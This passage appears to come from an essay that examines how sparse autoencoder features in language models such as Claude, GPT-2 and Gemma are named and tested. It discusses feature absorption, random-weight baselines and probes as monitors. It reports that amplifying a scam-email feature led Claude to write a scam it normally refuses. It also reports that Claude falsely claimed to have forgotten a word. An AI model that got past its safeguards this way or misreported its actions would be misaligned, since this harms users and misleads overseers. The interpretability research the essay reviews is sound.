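The name is therefore a guess based mostly on a feature's strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues had another Claude model rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features, from 0 (unrelated to the name) to 3 (the name fits exactly). Strong activations matched the names very well, but weak ones often didn't. According to the blog post, naming one of the features "Golden Gate Bridge" is like naming water "the drowning liquid", because the name fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations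 and the text is usually irrelevant to the bridge when the feature is active.

Templeton and colleagues argue that the largest activations affect the model most, and that weak ones often occur on something related to the feature's name, such as another landmark in San Francisco. That is a fair defence of the name, but anyone using the feature as a detector would still get many false alarms with a low threshold and miss cases with a high one.

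Measuring how many cases it would miss is harder. Templeton and colleagues had difficulty testing whether a feature activates on all the text that fits its name. As a basic check, they gave Claude the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active in every case. But a list of the texts that activate a feature most strongly, like the list of top photographs for the monarch butterfly unit, cannot show what the feature fails to respond to.

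### The scam-email feature

One feature on the longest list is named "scam emails". Templeton and colleagues print five short excerpts from texts that activated it strongly. Three are written like scams. In one, the writer begins by saying that the email will come as a surprise. Another offers a transfer of 41 million dollars through a barrister, and the third is a letter from someone who bought bitcoin early. In the other two excerpts, people chat about suspicious emails, and one person says that a message looks a bit spammy.

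The bitcoin letter appears to be a joke, because it is a reply in an online discussion about raising money. Nobody sent it to thousands of strangers, so it is not spam, and it isn't a real scam either. The feature seems to respond to a style of writing and to conversations about that style. This is still more abstract than responding to a word such as "barrister", since the three letters share little vocabulary. But nothing in these excerpts suggests that the feature would respond to a shop's unsolicited newsletter.

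Strongly amplifying the feature made Claude write a scam email that it would normally refuse to write. In its summary of the research, Anthropic says such experiments show that features "causally shape the model's behavior". The experiments do show that later layers respond to the direction in a way that fits its name. However, Templeton and colleagues usually had to set features to values outside the range seen in ordinary text to get interesting results. The experiments therefore show what the later layers can do with the direction, but not what they do with it when a user pastes in a suspicious email. Anthropic presumes that the feature helps Claude recognise scams and warn people about them. One could test this by switching the feature off and counting how many warnings disappear.

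Another experiment by Templeton and colleagues shows why this test is needed. They asked Claude to complete "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", and switched off each active feature in turn. The five features that mattered most for the answer "Sacramento" stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. But the California feature was only the 97th most active on the prompt, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten that mattered most. When the question was about the team's biggest rival, the California feature hardly mattered. So strong activation doesn't show that the model relies on a feature, just as BERT didn't rely on the phrase boundaries that probes could read. Templeton and colleagues do describe their example as somewhat cherry-picked.

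A feature for errors in computer code has a better-supported name, because Templeton and colleagues tried to rule out simpler explanations. It responded to the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it doesn't just detect typos. It also responded to division by zero, which involves no typo. When the researchers forced the feature to a strongly negative value on a program with a bug, Claude predicted the output the program would have had without the bug. This fits Harding's third criterion well, since the altered activation misrepresents the program and Claude's answer is wrong in the corresponding way.

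The same approach would work for scams. It would require sincere requests for money, scam letters quoted in warnings, and scams that avoid the usual phrases.

### Mentioning spam and being spam

Many public features have "spam" in their labels, but several of them seem to respond to the word rather than to spam itself. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists one in GPT-2 labeled "references to spam and associated concepts". The autoencoder for this feature takes as its input the residual stream before the first layer, where each vector contains only the token and its position. The feature therefore can't depend on the rest of the sentence, and a scam letter without the right tokens can't activate it.

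A feature from the middle of the same model is labeled "mentions of spam in various contexts". According to Neuronpedia, it is active on about one token in 4,800 and most promotes the continuation "ming", followed by "spam". This suggests that it is active on the word "spam" and helps GPT-2 finish "spamming". People write "spam" in articles about email and complaints about online forums, but spammers have little reason to use the word.

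Neuronpedia's label for a feature in a Llama model refers to "indicators of fraudulent spam emails", particularly advance-fee scams, which promise a large sum in return for a smaller payment. Like the label for the scam feature in Claude, it describes the contents of the emails. But the words that the feature promotes have no obvious connection to fraud, so the label depends entirely on the texts that activate the feature.

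Here are four invented messages that would help to separate these possibilities:

| Message | Has the word "spam" | Reads like a scam | Is spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend writes, "My spam folder is full again." | yes | no | no |
| A stranger offers thousands of people a share of an inheritance | no | yes | yes |
| A customer forwards that letter to their bank to report it | no | yes | no |
| Ben receives the newsletter he never signed up for | no | no | yes |

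A feature for the word should be active only on the first message, one for the style of a scam only on the second and third, and one for spam itself only on the second and fourth. No feature can pick out the spam from the text alone, just as a filter could not tell Ana's newsletter from Ben's.

Some labels are too vague for this test. Neuronpedia labels one Gemma feature "email spam like content or unrelated text sequences", which would be hard to refute. It gives another Gemma feature two labels from different language models, "references to spam or unsolicited content" and "spam and advertising". An advertisement that someone asked for would fit only the second. Neuronpedia's label for a third feature groups spam with violence and discrimination. If that label is right, the feature stands for something like harmful content, and spam is one example.

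Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, a collection of tools for studying Gemma models, describes a feature as "a detector that lights up whenever the AI recognizes a specific concept". For most features with "spam" in their names, the label isn't enough to justify that description. A feature can help the model complete the word "spamming" without recognising spam.

### The length of the list

The features an autoencoder finds depend on how many it has room for. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest autoencoder, two related ones in the next and eleven in the largest. They call this feature splitting. All three autoencoders describe the same layer of the same model, so it would be odd to ask how many San Francisco features Claude really has. One could say that the larger autoencoders just give more detail, as a map of the city's districts gives more detail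 than a map of California.

The length of the list also determines which concepts appear. Claude can name every borough of London, but only about 60% of them had a feature in the largest autoencoder. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, whether a concept had its own feature depended on how often its name occurred in text. The chance was about even for a concept that occurred slightly less than once in N tokens, where N is the number of working features. With 12 million working features, that frequency is a little below once in 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a list of around a billion working features.

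Whether there is a feature for scam emails depends on how common scam emails are in the autoencoder's training text, not on how much Claude uses the concept. The network may also have a concept that has no feature of its own, because several features can identify something together. For example, Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and a feature for New York State could together identify New York City.

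The critical blog post took 22 safety-related features that Templeton and colleagues listed from their smallest autoencoder and found counterparts for seven of them in the longer list from the largest. A commenter replied that the published lists were never meant to be complete, and was 80% confident that a search of all 34 million features would find at least some of the other 15. That is a good objection, and the matching also depends on judgement. For example, the post found no counterpart for the feature "descriptions of phishing or spoofing attacks", although the longer list includes the scam-email feature. I would also count these as different, because one is about describing an attack and the other is about the text of one, but someone else could reasonably treat them as a match.

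None of this settles whether the features exist in the network. Bricken and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description. They suggest that features have some existence beyond a single model, because similar ones appear in different models. They also deliberately chose a simple encoder, because a more powerful method might recover features from the activations that the model itself could not extract. Researchers use linear probes for the same reason. A sparse autoencoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own layers, which makes it more plausible that the model could use the features it finds.

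### Words that begin with S

People disagree about what a scam is, so it is hard to tell whether a scam-email feature misses some scams. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) avoids this problem by studying the first letters of words. Anyone can check whether a word begins with S, and a language model needs this information for some tasks, such as spelling.

"A is for Absorption" (Chanin et al., 2024) tests whether sparse autoencoder features reliably track a word's first letter. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the letter from the activations of language models, including Gemma 2, and identified the features that best matched each letter. They then looked for words on which the probe was right but these features were inactive. One feature looked like a clear detector of words that begin with S, but it was inactive on "short". A separate feature for "short" was active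 instead, and its direction included part of the direction for S. When they switched features off, the "short" feature, rather than the general S feature, affected the model's spelling of the word. They call this feature absorption, because the specific feature takes over part of the general feature's function. They found it across hundreds of autoencoders, and changing the number of features or the strength of the sparsity penalty was not enough to prevent it.

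This happens because of the loss. Suppose a network represents "begins with S" by a direction s and the word "short" by a direction t, both of length 1 and at right angles. The activations are s on "sand", ignoring the word's other properties, and s + t on "short". The obvious list of features has one for s and one for t. An absorbing list keeps the feature for s but replaces the other with one that points halfway between s and t.

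| List | Active on "sand" | Active on "short" | Penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | S feature at 1 | S feature at 1, "short" feature at 1 | 2λ |
| Absorbing features | S feature at 1 | combined feature at 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Both lists rebuild the activations perfectly, but the absorbing list has a lower sparsity penalty. The encoder can also compute it easily. If the S feature subtracts the t part of the activations from the s part, it gets 1 − 0 = 1 on "sand" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". The penalty therefore falls by 0.59λ every time "short" occurs, and the reconstruction stays perfect because "short" always begins with S.

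The same could happen whenever one property implies another. If an autoencoder had one feature for scam emails and another for lottery scams, the general feature might not activate on lottery scams. The texts that activated it most would still all be scams, so its label would look right, but a monitor that relied on it would miss the lottery scams. I don't know of anyone who has checked this for the feature in Claude.

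Absorption is the clearest case in which the autoencoder creates a category, here "begins with S, except for 'short'". The exception comes from the sparsity penalty, not from a gap in the network's own signal, because the probe still classifies "short" correctly. In the example with "sand" and "short", the S feature's direction is still exactly s, so adding that direction to the network's activations would have the right effect, even though the feature's own activations are misleading. A feature can therefore pass a test in which researchers amplify it and still be a bad detector.

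### Features in networks that have learned nothing

If features show what a network has learned, an autoencoder should do much worse on a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the ordinary models and on copies with random weights, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and had a language model name each feature.

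To score a name, they marked tokens in several passages, gave the language model the name, and asked it which passages had the right tokens marked. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of every word, so even two occurrences of "spam" had different vectors. The scores fell almost to chance, so the test can detect when there is nothing to name.

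The likely reason is that a random network still receives words. The word "spam" produces the same vector every time it enters the network, and random layers mostly preserve the differences between words. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "spam", and "the word 'spam'" will be a correct name for it. Heap and colleagues grant that the autoencoder may be describing such a network accurately. But a high score for the name doesn't show that training produced the feature.

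They did find one clear difference. Features in trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers contain more abstract features, while features in random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens in every layer. The scores also separated the two kinds of network better when the models were small, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer model. Heap and colleagues also mention a chess study in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

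This makes the two GPT-2 features weak evidence of an abstract concept, since a feature for the word "spam" could appear in a network that has learned nothing. The scam-email feature is probably stronger evidence, because it responds to letters that share no telltale word. Running the same autoencoder on a copy of Claude with random weights would show whether this is right.

### Comparison with probes and prompts

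If an autoencoder has separated the concepts in a layer, its features should make good detectors of those concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on more than a hundred classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They focused on conditions where having the concepts already separated should help, such as few training examples, wrong labels, or test data that differ from the training data. Probes on the features sometimes beat ordinary probes on the activations. But when the researchers chose the best method for each task without looking at the test results, including feature probes among the options gave no consistent advantage.

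Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025 for requests with harmful intent. Unlike Wang and colleagues' probes, the team's ordinary linear probes were almost perfect even on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. A single feature could not separate even the training examples well. A combination of about twenty features could, but it still generalised worse than an ordinary probe. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

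These results count against the idea that the network has one feature for harmful intent and that the autoencoder has found it, but they don't show that the features are meaningless. A detector made of features can't use information in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Absorption would also hurt single features more than groups of features.

Features have done no better at changing what a model writes. *AxBench*, a 2025 comparison on two Gemma models, tested how well different methods could make a model bring up a given concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and the autoencoders' features were not competitive. The features were also worse at detecting concepts than simple methods such as the difference between two averages, which also gives a sentiment direction.

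Templeton and colleagues had found the opposite in a small experiment with seven concepts. They used one or two examples to find each feature and the same examples to compute a direction by subtraction. The two methods worked equally well for two of the concepts, and only the feature worked for the other five. However, they had chosen concepts whose features were already known to work, which gave the features an advantage. They also note that other methods may do as well or better with more examples.

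Arad, Mueller and Belinkov responded to *AxBench* in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025). They distinguish features that respond to a concept in the input from features that produce it in the output, and found that few do both well. After they removed features with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that use labelled examples. The *AxBench* result was therefore partly due to choosing features by the texts that activate them. This supports using sparse autoencoders for steering, but it also casts doubt on the usual practice of naming features after what they respond to, since a feature may not produce the concept it responds to.

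Other defenders accept the results but argue that the tests were the wrong kind. Peng, Movva and colleagues recommended in 2025 that researchers use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. Someone who wants to detect scam emails already has the concept and can label some examples, so a probe is the natural choice. Templeton and colleagues give an example of discovery. They asked Claude to forget a word, which it can't do, and it claimed to have done so. Just before this answer, a feature for inner conflict was active. When they amplified the feature, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. They say they might not have thought to look for inner conflict in advance, which a probe would have required.

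I think this is the best argument for the method, but it now applies to single units too, because they can be described automatically without anyone choosing a concept in advance. If units generally do as well as they did in Arora and colleagues' grammar circuits, autoencoders will be worth training mainly to find features that no single unit shows. The inner-conflict and scam-email features may be examples, but we would have to search Claude's units for both to find out.
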